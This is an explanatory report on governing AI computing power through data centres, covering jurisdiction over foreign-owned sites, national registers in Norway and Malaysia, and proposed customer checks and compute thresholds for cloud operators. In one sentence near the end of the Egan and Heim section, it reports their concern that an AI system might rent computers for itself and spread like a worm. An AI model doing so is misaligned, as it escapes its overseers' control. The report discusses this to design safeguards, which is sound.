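# Know-your-customer checks at data centres and the nationality principle in governing AI computing power

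## Why govern AI through data centres, and who has authority over them?

A data centre is a building or campus that houses many computers, along with the power supply, cooling and network links they need. Companies train and run the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models there, and some governments have begun to use data centres as a point of control over the technology. A government can order the company running a data centre to check its customers, and perhaps their models and data, before admitting them, much as a bank checks a person who opens an account. Such rules usually rest on a state's authority over its own territory. A government can also regulate its own companies when they run data centres in other countries. Those rules rest on nationality, and they can conflict with the authority of the country where the data centre is located.

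### What training and running a model require

An AI model of the kind behind a chatbot is a very long list of numbers. During training, computers process enormous quantities of text, images or other data and adjust the numbers a little at a time until the model predicts the data well. Running the trained model to answer a question is called inference. Both require computing power, or compute, mostly from specialised chips. A single training run uses vastly more compute than a single answer, but a popular service computes answers for millions of people. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, judged that inference already took most AI compute by early 2024.

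Ordinary office computers cannot train large AI systems. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) describes data centres with tens of thousands of AI chips and explains that training a large system requires the chips to be in one place. These facilities cost so much to build that many AI developers rent computing power instead of owning it.

Sastry and colleagues argued for governing AI through compute because chips are physical objects, whereas data, algorithms and trained models are files that anyone with a copy can duplicate. Outsiders can detect large numbers of chips, owners can deny people access to them, the work chips do can be counted, and a few companies dominate the key steps in making them.

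Detection has worked fairly well in practice. Analysts at Epoch AI, a research group, search satellite pictures for cooling equipment on the roof or beside the walls, rows of backup generators and a nearby electrical substation, which distinguish a modern AI data centre from a warehouse. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, where the analysts counted seven cooling towers, estimated 210.5 megawatts of cooling from the picture, and found almost exactly that capacity in a permit document. The biggest sites are hard to hide. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranks the Anthropic-Amazon site at New Carlisle first, with computing hardware that can draw about 1,037 megawatts, more than the roughly 800 megawatts that the city of San Diego uses on average. Smaller sites are easier to miss, and on 3 December 2026 Epoch AI estimated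 that it covered 46% of the world's working AI compute, with a range from 30% to 79%.

Counting is simpler still for a company that rents out chips, because it charges by the hour. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, point out that such a company can convert a customer's bill into a number of arithmetic operations. An Nvidia H100, the chip that Epoch AI uses as its yardstick, performs at most about 2 × 10¹⁵ low-precision operations a second, so ten thousand of them could perform at most about 5 × 10²⁵ in thirty days. Real jobs perform fewer, so the bill gives an upper limit. The company can also cut off a customer at any moment, which a chip seller cannot do after shipping the chip.

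These arguments apply mainly to the biggest AI projects. Compute is a rough measure of what a model can do, better algorithms get more out of the same chips, and some specialised models that need little compute already raise concerns about chemical and biological weapons. Sastry and colleagues acknowledge these points and add others, including customers' privacy and the danger of concentrating power in whoever controls the chips. They would leave small-scale computing alone.

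Satellite images also don't show who a data centre's customers are, which is why governments turn to the companies inside. Epoch AI's analysts often cannot find out who uses a site, or how much of it, because AI companies and their landlords keep the arrangements secret.

### The parties in one building

*Compute at Scale* (Pilz and Heim, 2023) divides a data centre into three layers: the supporting infrastructure (building, power, cooling, security), the hardware, and the computing that the hardware delivers. One company may own and use all three, but often several companies share them, and then it matters which one a law addresses.

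In a hypothetical case, a US company runs a data centre in Malaysia through a subsidiary registered there. The subsidiary owns the chips, which an American company designed, and a local estate company owns the land. The subsidiary rents compute to a firm in Singapore that is owned by a Chinese AI developer.

| Party | What it does | In the Malaysian case |
|---|---|---|
| Landowner | Owns the ground and sometimes the shell of the building | The local estate company |
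| Colocation landlord | Rents space, power and cooling to firms that install their own machines | None; the subsidiary runs the building |
| Chip owner | Owns the servers | The Malaysian subsidiary |
| Operator | Runs the data centre or sells cloud services from it | The US company, through the subsidiary |
| Reseller | Rents compute in bulk and sublets it | None that anyone has declared |
| Customer | Signs the contract and sends in the computing jobs | The Singapore firm |
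| Customer's parent | Owns or controls the customer | The Chinese AI developer |
| End user | Uses the finished product | Anyone who uses the developer's chatbot |

The subsidiary sells infrastructure as a service (IaaS). The customer rents computing power over a network and loads its own operating system and software, while the provider keeps the machines. Pilz and Heim note that cloud customers usually do not know where the hardware is. In colocation, by contrast, the customer brings the machines, and the landlord may have no dealings with the software.

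Most proposals rely on the data centre's operator. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2026), which catalogues data centre projects outside the United States, counts a company as an operator if it runs the data centre or provides cloud services, but not if it only supplies money or hardware. When a cloud company installs its servers in a colocation company's data centre, both companies seem to fit this definition, and they may come from different countries.

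The Malaysian case involves three nationalities that people often confuse. The operator is American with a Malaysian layer, the customer is Singaporean with a Chinese owner, and the chips are American-designed. Writers on "compute sovereignty", a state's control over the computing it depends on, use a slightly different list. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), Hawkins and colleagues distinguish the territory where the compute sits, the nationality of the provider and the nationality of the chip vendor. That list omits the customer, the main subject of know-your-customer checks.

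### Checking customers, an idea from banking

Governments have long required private firms to check on the public. Airlines verify passengers' identities and turn some away, which Heim and colleagues cite as a precedent for cloud companies. Banks' know-your-customer (KYC) checks are a closer model. They support laws against money laundering and terrorist financing, which in the United States are chiefly the Bank Secrecy Act and the 2001 USA PATRIOT Act, which amended it. As Egan and Heim summarise them, these laws require a bank to identify the customer, find the people who ultimately own or control it (its beneficial owners), look harder at risky clients, keep watching the account and report suspicious activity to the government. In 1989 the G7 governments set up the Financial Action Task Force, whose 40 recommendations give member countries a common framework for their own laws. The US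 rules have had mixed results. Regulators did not enforce the reporting rules between 1972 and 1985, and compliance stayed low until a $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston. Reports then rose sharply, but customers also grew more evasive. Some split large sums to stay under the $10,000 reporting line, a practice called structuring, which Congress later made a crime. Egan and Heim proposed a similar scheme for companies that sell compute, as Microsoft had already done. At a data centre, a KYC check is one type of entry check, which is any check on a customer, model, dataset or computing job before the operator admits it.

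### Making a rule and enforcing it

Jurisdiction is a state's lawful power over people and things. Oxman (2007), in *Jurisdiction of States*, divides it into the power to make rules, the power of courts to judge breaches of them, and the power to enforce them. A state can often make rules about conduct outside its borders, but it can rarely enforce them there. Under the standard view, set out in the American Society of International Law's *Jurisdictional, Preliminary, and Procedural Concerns* (2014), a state may not seize property in another country to satisfy its own court's judgment, and its officers may investigate or make arrests there only with that country's consent.

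In the invented case, American officials cannot enter the Malaysian building, question its staff or seize its servers unless Malaysia agrees. They can, however, summon the parent company's executives in the United States and fine the parent there. That makes the parent a jurisdictional hook, a legal ground on which a state claims authority over something otherwise outside its reach. Richardson and colleagues, who apply the term to data centre operators, warn that a claim does not amount to control. A government's ability to obtain data, cut off a customer or compel compliance depends on its enforcement power, the company's cooperation and agreements between states. Making a law is also not entirely separate from enforcing it. Oxman observes that merely passing a law can draw protests from other governments, because it carries an implied threat of enforcement.

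A state also needs a ground for making the rule in the first place. The International Law Commission, a body of legal experts, noted in the United Nations' *Extraterritorial jurisdiction* (2014) that states traditionally kept mainly to their own territory, apart from the fairly exceptional case of nationals who travelled. It named the growing number of multinational corporations among the reasons why rules that reach abroad are now common. For a list of grounds, American lawyers turn to the Restatement (Fourth) of the Foreign Relations Law of the United States, a summary from 2018 that is influential but is not itself a treaty or a statute. Four of its grounds matter most for data centres:

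- Territory: a state may regulate people, property and conduct inside its borders.
- Effects: a state may regulate conduct elsewhere that has a substantial effect inside its borders.
- Nationality: a state may regulate its own citizens and companies even when they act abroad.
- Protection of the state: a state may regulate foreigners abroad whose conduct threatens its security or another fundamental interest, as spying and counterfeiting do.

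Richardson and colleagues, like many lawyers, treat jurisdiction based on effects as part of the territorial principle. The Restatement also allows jurisdiction over conduct that harms a state's nationals abroad and over a few crimes, such as piracy and genocide, that any state may punish.

Some scholars think this catalogue is far too generous. Criddle (2024), in *Extraterritoriality's Empire*, argues that every people has a right to decide its own laws, and that a state violates this right when it imposes its laws on foreigners abroad without their consent. Criddle allows rules that the other people has freely accepted, for instance by treaty, and rules for a state's own nationals abroad, provided they keep full political rights at home. On this view, a US rule for a US operator is easier to defend than a US rule aimed directly at the operator's Singapore customer. The argument applies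 only loosely to companies, though, because it concerns citizens, and a subsidiary cannot vote anywhere.

### Who could claim authority over the Malaysian site

The grounds are alternatives, and Oxman notes that several states may have one over the same matter. Here at least four do.

| State | Territory | Nationality | Effects, or protection of the state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malaysia | The building, the machines and what people do there | The subsidiary, as a company on its register | Adds little, since the site is on Malaysian soil |
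| United States | Nothing at the site itself | The parent company, and perhaps the subsidiary | Substantial harm in the US from the customer's model, or a threat to US security |
| Singapore | Whatever the customer's staff do from Singapore | The customer | Substantial harm in Singapore |
| China | Whatever the developer's staff do from China, including remote work on the Malaysian chips | The developer, and perhaps the Singapore firm | Substantial harm in China, or a threat to Chinese security |
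| Countries of the end users | Use of the finished model on their soil | Their own citizens and companies among the users | Substantial harm there |

The United States can also claim authority through the chips, because its export controls restrict who may receive advanced AI chips. This claim rests on the hardware, so it would hold even if the operator were entirely Malaysian. Nationality is already a basis for authority over data. Richardson and colleagues point out that the United States and China both have laws that compel their companies to answer government requests for data, wherever the data is stored.

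The word "perhaps" in the table reflects a dispute over how to determine a company's nationality. States assign it by place of registration, by seat or, for some purposes, by who controls the company. If the control test makes the Malaysian subsidiary American, it also makes the Singapore customer Chinese, and China can claim authority over that customer on the same ground.

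## What can a state control because a data centre stands on its soil?

In the invented Malaysian case, Malaysia can send its own officials and police into the data centre. Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins (2024), in *Compute North vs. Compute South*, call territorial jurisdiction the most enforceable kind and say that small states have it as well as large ones. The United States can regulate the leading AI developers because many are American, and the European Union can regulate them because they want its customers. Lehdonvirta and colleagues suggest that a country with neither advantage could still impose rules on AI if the computing took place within its borders. Its ability to do so depends a good deal on how easily the computing can move elsewhere.

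### Permits, electricity and seizure

A government has the most influence over a data centre before it is built. In Norway, according to the law firm Schjødt's *New resolutions on data centres from the Norwegian Parliament* (2026), the municipality decides whether a company may build, the national energy directorate licenses the power infrastructure, and the grid companies judge whether they have spare capacity. Nobody decides how many data centres the country should have. In March 2026 parliament declined to adopt a national licence that would have required data centres to be useful to society and open about their owners and customers. The proposal's sponsors complained that municipalities often do not know who a local data centre's customers are.

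Singapore's parliament passed a law in October 2026 that requires operators to hold a licence for any data centre whose computing equipment draws at least 3 megawatts, according to CNA's *MPs back tighter data centre regulations but raise questions on competitiveness, sustainability*. Colocation and cloud sites of at least 10 megawatts need a separate security licence, as do cloud companies that earn at least S$100 million a year from users in Singapore. For most breaches, the regulator can fine a licensee up to S$1 million or 10% of its annual turnover in Singapore, whichever is higher. Thailand went further and froze approvals for new projects in 2026 while it wrote national standards, as The Straits Times notes in *Major data centres to meet stricter security, resilience rules*.

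Singapore's conditions cover wasted energy, fire, flood, cyberattacks and recovery from breakdowns. The UK government's *Data centres*, a policy paper last updated in March 2026, has a similar aim. Larger sites would become essential services and would have to manage risks under the supervision of Ofcom, the communications regulator. Both governments mainly want the machines to keep running. A licence could also carry conditions about customers or AI models, but that would be a new use for it.

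The host state can also use its control over electricity as leverage. Since July 2026, Norway's government has been able to move a customer up the queue for a grid connection when national security requires it, according to the law firm CMS's *Changes to the Norwegian Energy Act and the Norwegian Data Centre Regulation* (2026). Companies further back can lose capacity they had reserved, and a half-finished site can lose the supply for its later phases. Nobody loses power already in use, so the state has less leverage once a data centre is running.

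The host state also has powers over data centres that are already running. Norway's *Forskrift om datasenter* (2024), a regulation from the Ministry of Digitalisation and Public Administration, lets the communications authority, Nkom, order operators in a crisis to run their services with staff and technology in Norway. Such an order could temporarily shut a foreign parent company's engineers out of a Norwegian site, which matters when the operator's home state is also giving it instructions.

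Police can also seize machines. In Norway, they need reasonable grounds to suspect a crime and to think that the object will serve as evidence, according to the government's consultation paper *Forslag til endringer i datasenterforskriften* (2025). They then have to find the right machine among many similar ones. In colocation, each customer's equipment has its own place, so good records can identify it. Cloud customers share hardware and only software separates them, so an officer who removes a server may take other customers' work and leave the suspect's job running on another server. Even when police seize a machine that holds a model, the developer may have other copies abroad.

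A host state may also try to control what the machines compute, as Norway is doing with cryptocurrency mining, in which computers perform calculations to earn digital coins. In June 2025 its government announced a temporary ban on new data centres that mine with the most power-intensive technology, to save electricity for other industries (Reuters, *Norway plans temporary ban on power-intensive cryptocurrency mining*, 2025). In March 2026 parliament asked the government to formally propose a ban on new mining sites. A third law firm, BAHR, noted in *Norway and Data centres* that nobody had yet defined mining for this purpose or decided how to treat a facility for which mining is only a sideline. A ban on uncertified AI training would make these questions harder, because a company can spend an hour adjusting an existing model on chips used to answer customers' questions for the rest of the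 day.

### A count of cloud regions in 2023

Lehdonvirta and colleagues wanted to know which countries hosted enough AI compute for such rules to matter. In October 2023 they went through the websites and customer interfaces of six cloud companies: Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent. They listed every cloud region, a cluster of linked data centres in one area that a customer selects when renting. For each region they noted which of five Nvidia graphics processing units (GPUs), the kind of processor that does most AI work, were on offer. Between October 2023 and April 2024 they also interviewed five researchers, three people from the big cloud companies and two from policy, all found through their own professional networks.

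One count found 187 cloud regions in 39 countries. Customers could rent AI chips in 101 of those regions, spread over 30 countries. China had 27 of the 101 and the United States had 22, together nearly as many as the 52 in the rest of the world. The American regions had better chips. Eight of them offered the H100, then Nvidia's newest, and the only other region that did was in the Netherlands. US export controls kept the H100 out of China.

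From the age of the chips the researchers sorted countries into groups.

| Group | Countries in October 2023 | Best chips for rent | What the host could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute North | The United States, China and 15 others, among them Japan, France, India and Singapore | A100 (2020) or H100 (2023) | Models and datasets on their way into training |
| Compute South | 13, among them Malaysia, Brazil, Indonesia and Switzerland | V100 (2017) | Finished systems that companies want to run on local machines |
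| Compute Desert | All other countries, among them Norway, Finland and the United Arab Emirates | None | Nothing of this kind |

To train a large model, a developer must send its algorithm and data to a site with fast chips. A Compute North government could require independent auditors to certify both before training starts, and so influence AI systems later used worldwide. The V100 chips in the Compute South may be too slow for such training but can still run finished models for users. A Compute South government can therefore act only after the developer has made the important choices, and can do little more than allow or block the model. Governments in the Compute Desert depend on services developed and run abroad. Lehdonvirta and colleagues thought the rich ones could compensate through diplomacy or by buying their own machines, but saw few such prospects for the poor ones.

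These counts describe October 2023, and an Oxford study updated them in 2025. Some were soon out of date. The United Arab Emirates had three cloud regions, none with AI chips, but by 2025 it had an agreement with the United States to build what The Cipher Brief described as the largest AI campus outside the US. Malaysia had a single region with V100s, but by November 2026 it had approved 117 data centre projects, 55 of them already in operation, according to The Vanguard USA's *Malaysia Plans Law on Data Center GPU and Power Disclosure* (2026).

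Lehdonvirta and colleagues admit that their method counts a region with fifty chips the same as a region with fifty thousand. Their interviewees said that some regions had so few chips that only a few customers could use them at once. None would give figures, which the cloud companies treat as highly confidential, but most thought American regions held more chips of any given type than regions elsewhere. China's lead of 27 regions to 22 is therefore weak evidence of who had more compute. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace has since described the United States as dominating the worldwide building boom.

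The researchers also left out companies' private clusters, Google's own AI chips and government machines. Finland, for example, had one cloud region without AI chips, which put it in the Compute Desert. Yet the Finnish town of Kajaani hosts LUMI, a European public supercomputer with 11,912 GPUs from Nvidia's competitor AMD. The Finnish government would therefore have had a lot of hardware to inspect if it had wanted to check AI training.

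### Sending the work abroad

A developer that dislikes one country's training rules can train in another. Interviews in the 2024 study help explain why this is fairly easy. Cloud companies first put their strongest chips in the United States because the early developers of large models worked there. As demand grew elsewhere, developers could usually send training jobs to American regions without losing much performance, so the companies had little reason to build the same capacity in every country. Sixty terabytes of text cross a ten-gigabit-per-second connection in about thirteen hours, while a big training run can last weeks or months and no user is waiting for a reply. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) likewise treats training as far less dependent on location than inference.

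Some training is harder to move. One interviewee spoke of European public bodies and companies that needed to train large models on data they could not take out of Europe. A developer that has put billions into one campus, with its own substation and cooling, also cannot rebuild it abroad in a month. Brookings warns that host states could gain leverage over the United States for this reason, if much of the American AI industry came to rely on foreign sites that would be costly to leave. A host state's rule on training would therefore constrain a company with its own campus there, or with data that has to stay, more than a customer that rents by the hour and would probably switch to another region.

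Many governments are competing for data centre investment and know that strict rules could drive it away. Brookings lists cheap energy, subsidies and permissive building rules among the attractions of the Gulf states. Members of Singapore's parliament asked whether the new licences would send investors to neighbouring countries. Malaysia has even more to lose, since data centres made up 35.2% of the investment it approved between January and September 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* (2026). A rule on training AI models would be hardest to escape in the United States, where the best chips are. But the United States can already regulate most of the leading developers as American companies, so it has the least need to regulate them by territory.

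Inference looks more closely tied to a place, because delay matters to users. Light in glass fibre travels roughly 200,000 kilometres a second, so a server 5,000 kilometres away adds at least 50 milliseconds to each exchange. That can spoil a spoken conversation with a voice assistant, but it makes no noticeable difference to a chatbot that takes several seconds to write its answer. The cost of moving data is another reason to serve users from nearby, but neither delay nor cost is enough to stop a company from serving Malaysians from Japan.

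For that reason, "gatekeeping" overstates the Compute South's position. A government there can stop a company from running a model on local machines. Stopping its residents from using the same model on foreign machines takes a different kind of law, such as an order to block the service or a rule for anyone who sells it in the country. Hosting data centres doesn't make those laws more effective. The distinction between training and inference has also blurred since 2023. Brookings counts the inference that researchers do while developing frontier models as part of development, so a host whose checks applied only to training would miss some of the development work it meant to catch.

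### What operators have to report

States often do not know which data centres they host. Norway began a national register in January 2025 and claims to be the first European country with one (Data Center Dynamics, 2025). Every company that sells data centre services must register with Nkom, the communications regulator. So must anyone who runs a data centre for their own purposes with a subscribed supply above 0.5 megawatts, about a two-thousandth of what the largest American AI sites can draw. Defence and police facilities are exempt from this second rule. Operators must register before they start, but may start as soon as they have sent the form. Nkom describes the duty as "not an approval scheme" in slides published by Datacenter Forum. An operator that fails to register can be fined up to 5% of turnover.

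On 12 November 2026, Malaysia's investment, trade and industry minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said that applicants for new data centres would have to disclose who would run them, where, and how many GPUs they were bringing in (AsiaOne, *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use*, 2026). The government intends to write this duty into law, and the Digital Ministry is drafting a Digital Infrastructure (Data Centre) Bill that it expects to put before parliament in 2027.

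| What the government learns | Norway, in force | Malaysia, as announced in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Operator and site | Name, legal form, location, a representative and, since July 2026, the building's owner | Operator and location |
| Electricity | Subscribed capacity | Consumption |
| Chips | Nothing | Number of imported GPUs, if they fall under US export controls |
| Customers | Norwegian public bodies at registration; named customers on request | Collection has begun; no details yet of customers in China |
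| Work the machines do | A description of the services, and an estimate of the share of power that goes to cryptocurrency mining | Nothing announced |

Norway's form would not reveal whether a site contains AI chips. Nkom, the regulator, can look further by demanding information and ordering an independent security audit at the operator's expense. For its first round of inspections, in the autumn of 2025, it picked 17 operators, including large cloud sites, colocation companies and small local facilities, and had them assess their own cybersecurity with an online tool from the National Security Authority. Nkom's *Tilsynsrapport, IKT-sikkerhet i datasenter* (2026) gives an average self-assessed score of 7.7 out of 10. The inspectors worked from documents, and Nkom meant the exercise partly as an introduction to an industry it had only just begun to supervise.

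The Norwegian rule closest to a know-your-customer check took effect on 1 July 2026. Operators must now keep current records of their customers' names, contact details and the location of any of their own equipment they keep in the building. Under certain conditions, mostly related to national security and crime, operators must hand over particular customers' details to Nkom, the National Security Authority, the security police, the ordinary police or prosecutors. The rule is partly meant to counter espionage. According to the Norwegian government's *An industry that contributes to a more secure and prepared Norway*, foreign states have rented servers in the country while posing as legitimate businesses, and could use them to break into targets in Norway and elsewhere.

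In the 2025 consultation paper the government compared data centres with banks, another industry that needs its own rules. The records it proposed contain much less information than a bank's: a name, an address, a company number, a telephone number, an email address and a website. They cover only the operator's direct customers. If the Singapore firm in the invented case rented from a Norwegian site, the records would name the firm but not its Chinese owner. The proposal also exempted companies that run large data centres for their own cloud services from giving customer details to the police, on the grounds that a request would probably cover many customers and expose business secrets. These companies would still have to answer requests from Nkom and the National Security Authority.

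Malaysia began by controlling the chips because it has a smuggling problem. Johari said some parties had rented space in Malaysian data centres, imported GPUs and later shipped them out, according to The Vanguard USA. Malaysia has controlled the export, transit and transshipment of powerful US-origin AI chips since July 2025, The Jakarta Post reports. These controls apply when a chip crosses the border, so they don't cover a foreign customer who rents the chip over a network while it stays in the data centre. This problem arose in November 2026 with Speedmatrix, the Malaysian unit of the Singapore cloud company Megaspeed, which faced allegations that it had helped channel Nvidia chips to Chinese users. Johari first said that if the company had bought the chips for its own data centres, he could not see which law would apply. Later that month he said agencies were checking the matter. Megaspeed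 says it takes its obligations under US export law extremely seriously.

The disclosure duty would apply only to GPUs subject to US export controls, so the United States would in effect decide which chips Malaysia counts. The electricity figures could help catch false declarations, since a site that has imported thousands of chips and draws almost no power would be suspicious. But they cannot replace a count of the chips, because a hall of busy chips can draw as much power as a bigger hall that is half idle. The technology site Tom's Hardware, cited by The Vanguard USA, called it "virtually impossible" to work out the number of chips from power consumption alone. The minister has not said whether operators must give models and serial numbers, or whether inspectors will visit.

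Customers will be harder to document than chips. Royce Tan, an analyst at MBSB Research in Malaysia, told The Star that operators had never had to disclose who their customers were, and that most were bound by confidentiality agreements. Tan added that colocation companies may know little about who ultimately uses the machines in their buildings.

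## What would a check on customers, models and datasets at entry consist of?

An operator that rents out chips knows much more about its customers than a colocation landlord does. It has each customer's name, billing address and means of payment, and it meters every hour of use for billing. An entry check would build on these records and could cover who the customer is, how much compute it uses, and what model and data it brings. Identity checks and compute metering are established practice, and some places require identity checks by law. Checking models and data before admitting them is still mostly a proposal. Heim and colleagues concluded in 2024 that operators could not do it without looking at customers' code and data, which they normally promise not to do.

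The checks described above concern companies that rent machines. Someone who only uses a chatbot is a customer of the AI company, which may run checks of its own. BlueDot, which publishes introductions to AI safety, treats the two kinds of check as separate proposals. All four AI platforms surveyed in *Beyond Training* identify each account and keep logs of its requests, though the paper does not count this as full KYC.

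### Egan and Heim's scheme

Egan and Heim would check only customers whose total compute use passes a threshold. In 2023 they suggested starting at the amount used to train GPT-4 or Claude 2, then among the leading models. Training GPT-4 had cost an estimated $50 million, so anyone who reached the threshold could afford the paperwork. Government and industry would revise the threshold regularly. They might lower it as better algorithms got more out of the same chips, or raise it if society became better at coping with powerful AI.

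Compute use adds up over time, so a customer can cross the threshold without announcing a large project. The operator would keep a running total and set warnings, for example at 50% and 80% of the threshold. If the customer reached the threshold before completing the check, the operator would cut off its access. Egan and Heim expected few customers to cross the threshold unexpectedly, since a customer usually has to negotiate an order of this size with sales staff, and most customers use either far less compute than the threshold or far more.

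The customer would supply its name, proof of incorporation, registered address, articles of association and tax number, and a list of its directors and senior managers. For key staff and beneficial owners, the operator would also record any aliases, date and place of birth, nationality, home address and the number of a government identity document. It would compare these details with official registries. The customer would describe in broad terms what it wanted the compute for, and the operator would look into anyone the customer sublet it to. Egan and Heim use the US Treasury's definition of a beneficial owner as someone who has substantial control over the company or owns at least 25% of it. Five partners with 20% each would all fall below the ownership threshold, so the operator would have to work out which of them had substantial control.

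The operator would then report high-risk customers to the US government. Some signs of high risk are simple to look up, such as a place on a US sanctions list or on the Entity List, which names foreign parties that need a licence to receive controlled American goods. Others call for judgment:

- The customer or its owners are based in a country of concern, or its board has significant ties to one.
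- Large amounts of data flow to or from such a country.
- Nobody can tell where the customer's money comes from.
- The customer asks for far more compute than developers of leading models typically use.

A report would not automatically lead to a refusal. Egan and Heim wanted a new export rule requiring operators to get a licence before selling above-threshold compute to companies on the Entity List. They also wanted the government to be able to order an operator to pause or end service to a customer that broke the scheme's rules. They opposed a general ban on Chinese customers because they thought American cloud companies would lose business while China built up its own industry.

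In the hypothetical Malaysian case, Egan and Heim's check would reveal the Chinese developer behind the Singapore firm, which Norway's customer records would not. The operator would report the firm to Washington, but the firm would still get its chips if neither it nor the developer was on a list.

To avoid the poor compliance of the early years of the banking rules, Egan and Heim proposed substantial fines for deliberate breaches, spot checks and perhaps rewards for whistleblowers. They also raised the possibility that an AI system might try to rent computers for itself and spread to them like a computer worm, and wanted operators to check that a real legal entity was behind each customer.

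*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) sets out a similar procedure for companies that sell AI chips abroad. These exporters already collect basic company documents and sometimes compare them with business registries. In high-risk cases, the paper proposes that they trace the buyer's owners, screen every name against the US government's lists and sign a standard form stating that they had done so. They would submit the form online to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that administers export controls. BIS could compare the forms with licences and shipping records to find exporters that had sent thousands of chips to a buyer without filing one. This would help with the problem, common to all KYC schemes, that a company may prefer not to know about its customers. BIS already tells exporters not to "self-blind",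 for instance by having sales staff discourage customers from discussing what the chips are for.

Avellar and Grunewald rate these checks as moderately effective. Screening software can miss an owner hidden behind several shell companies if its data is out of date. They also note that an exporter's check works only before the sale. A cloud operator can repeat its check for as long as the customer keeps renting.

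### From 10²⁶ operations to chips and days

In *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)*, a comment submitted to BIS in December 2023, Heim and Egan adopted the threshold of 10²⁶ operations that President Biden's executive order on AI had introduced a few weeks earlier. They calculated that a customer would need at least 48,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 60 days to reach it, if the chips achieved 40% of their maximum speed. Chips run well below their maximum speed because they spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from other chips.

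An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second on 16-bit numbers, a common format in training. (Its higher maximum of about 2 × 10¹⁵ is for 8-bit numbers.) At 40% utilisation it performs 4 × 10¹⁴ a second, or about 3.5 × 10¹⁹ a day. At that rate, 10²⁶ operations take roughly 2.9 million chip-days, which a customer can split between chips and days as it likes.

| H100 chips rented | Days to 10²⁶ operations at 40% utilisation | Days if the operator assumes full speed |
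|---|---|---|
| 512 | About 5,650 (over 15 years) | About 2,260 (over 6 years) |
| 10,000 | 289 | 116 |
| 48,000 | 60 | 24 |
| 100,000 | 29 | 12 |

Heim and Egan chose 512 chips as the point above which customers usually had to negotiate with the cloud company in 2023, when chips were scarce. A customer who stayed below it would have needed more than fifteen years to use 2.9 million chip-days. That much computing would have cost about $350 million at $5 per chip-hour, a typical price at the time.

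The last column matters because the bill records hours, not utilisation. Suppose a customer rents 48,000 chips and runs them at 40% utilisation. If the operator assumes full speed, the 50% warning comes on day 12, the 80% warning on day 19, and the count reaches the threshold on day 24, when the customer has performed only about 4 × 10²⁵ operations. If the operator assumes 40%, the warnings come on days 30 and 48. If a rule gave only the number 10²⁶, operators would have to choose which utilisation to assume and which number format to count in. Heim and colleagues illustrate the same threshold with 60,000 H100s running for 90 days at 34%, but those chips would perform about 1.6 × 10²⁶ operations in that time and pass 10²⁶ in 57 days.

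A customer can also cross the threshold without training a model of that size, because developers run many experiments and restarts. Egan and Heim estimate that development uses two to four times as much compute in total as the final training run. A customer's bill is therefore more useful for deciding whom to question than for proving that someone has trained a very large model.

Egan and Heim counted fewer than a dozen developers training at anything like this scale in 2023. The threshold is much easier to reach now. An eight-chip H100 server draws up to about 10 kilowatts, so the Anthropic-Amazon site at New Carlisle, if filled with H100s, would hold roughly 800,000 of them and could perform 10²⁶ operations in under a week. Egan and Heim anticipated this and asked for regular reviews of the threshold.

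### The operator as securer, record keeper, verifier and enforcer

Heim and colleagues place KYC in a wider scheme that gives the operator four roles. Their judgments of what was feasible date from early 2024.

| Role | What the operator does | How feasible it was |
|---|---|---|
| Securer | Protects models, algorithms and data from theft, with guards, access controls and network defences | Good enough against opportunists, but not against hackers backed by a state |
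| Record keeper | Keeps records of customers and their use of the machines | Highly feasible, since operators already keep most of them |
| Verifier | Checks who the customer is, how much compute it uses, what kind of job it runs and perhaps which code and data | Feasible for identity and amount, and probably for the kind of job if it is large; impossible for specific code or data without looking at them |
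| Enforcer | Slows, limits or cuts off a customer that breaks a rule | Easy for a whole account; impossible for one particular model without looking at the customer's files |

How much a government learns depends on whether the operator acts as a record keeper or a verifier. A record keeper stores information and hands it over when the law requires, for instance when accident investigators want to know who trained the system that failed. A verifier compares what the customer says with what it does. Heim and colleagues would have verifiers check riskier customers continuously and others only now and then, as tax authorities do. They suggest that operators report to the government only when they have reasonable grounds to suspect a breach, so that most customers' details never leave the company.

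In one example, the law requires developers to notify the government before training a model above a compute threshold. A customer rents enough chips to do so but says it is training several smaller models. The operator checks this claim against the pattern of use, though the technical methods for doing so have limits, and refers the case to the regulator if the two don't match. Alternatively, the operator withholds the chips until the customer proves that it has notified the government. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) similarly proposes that operators refuse above-threshold compute to unverified users, and ask customers to document their project and confirm that they follow the safety rules.

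The enforcer does not have to rely on the verifier, because police or an intelligence agency may know something about a customer whose documents pass the check, and can ask the operator to act on it.

The scheme works less well when the operator and the AI developer are close partners or the same company, as at Google, because both then gain from a false report. Heim and colleagues suggest more outside scrutiny in such cases, including whistleblower programmes and direct inspections. Egan and Heim wanted to keep open the option of applying their scheme to companies that train on their own machines. Otherwise a developer could avoid the check by buying chips instead of renting them.

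### What a check on models and data would need

Lehdonvirta and colleagues suggested that auditors could certify algorithms and datasets before training, but did not specify what the auditors would examine. A certificate would need at least a declared purpose, records of where the model and the data came from, a way to link these to the actual files, and a rule for what happens when the files change.

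The customer's purpose is the easiest of these to collect but among the hardest to confirm. An operator can ask whether the customer intends to train a new model, adjust an existing one or serve users, and judge whether the answer is plausible. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) gives the example of a major AI company that claims to have spent $1 billion of compute on weather simulations. Avellar and Grunewald propose comparing the declared purpose with the customer's line of business, and would be suspicious of a biology laboratory with unusually heavy compute use. They rate the method's effectiveness as low because a determined customer can set up or buy a company whose business matches the declared purpose.

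If the customer brings an existing model, the record should list who trained it, its version, any earlier model it derives from and the tests it has passed. Developers often start from a model someone else published, so the record may have to go back through several companies, some of which kept poor notes or no longer exist. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) suggests that special hardware could produce receipts showing that a model in use was trained or tested according to the rules. A customer who trains from scratch has only program code and a plan to document.

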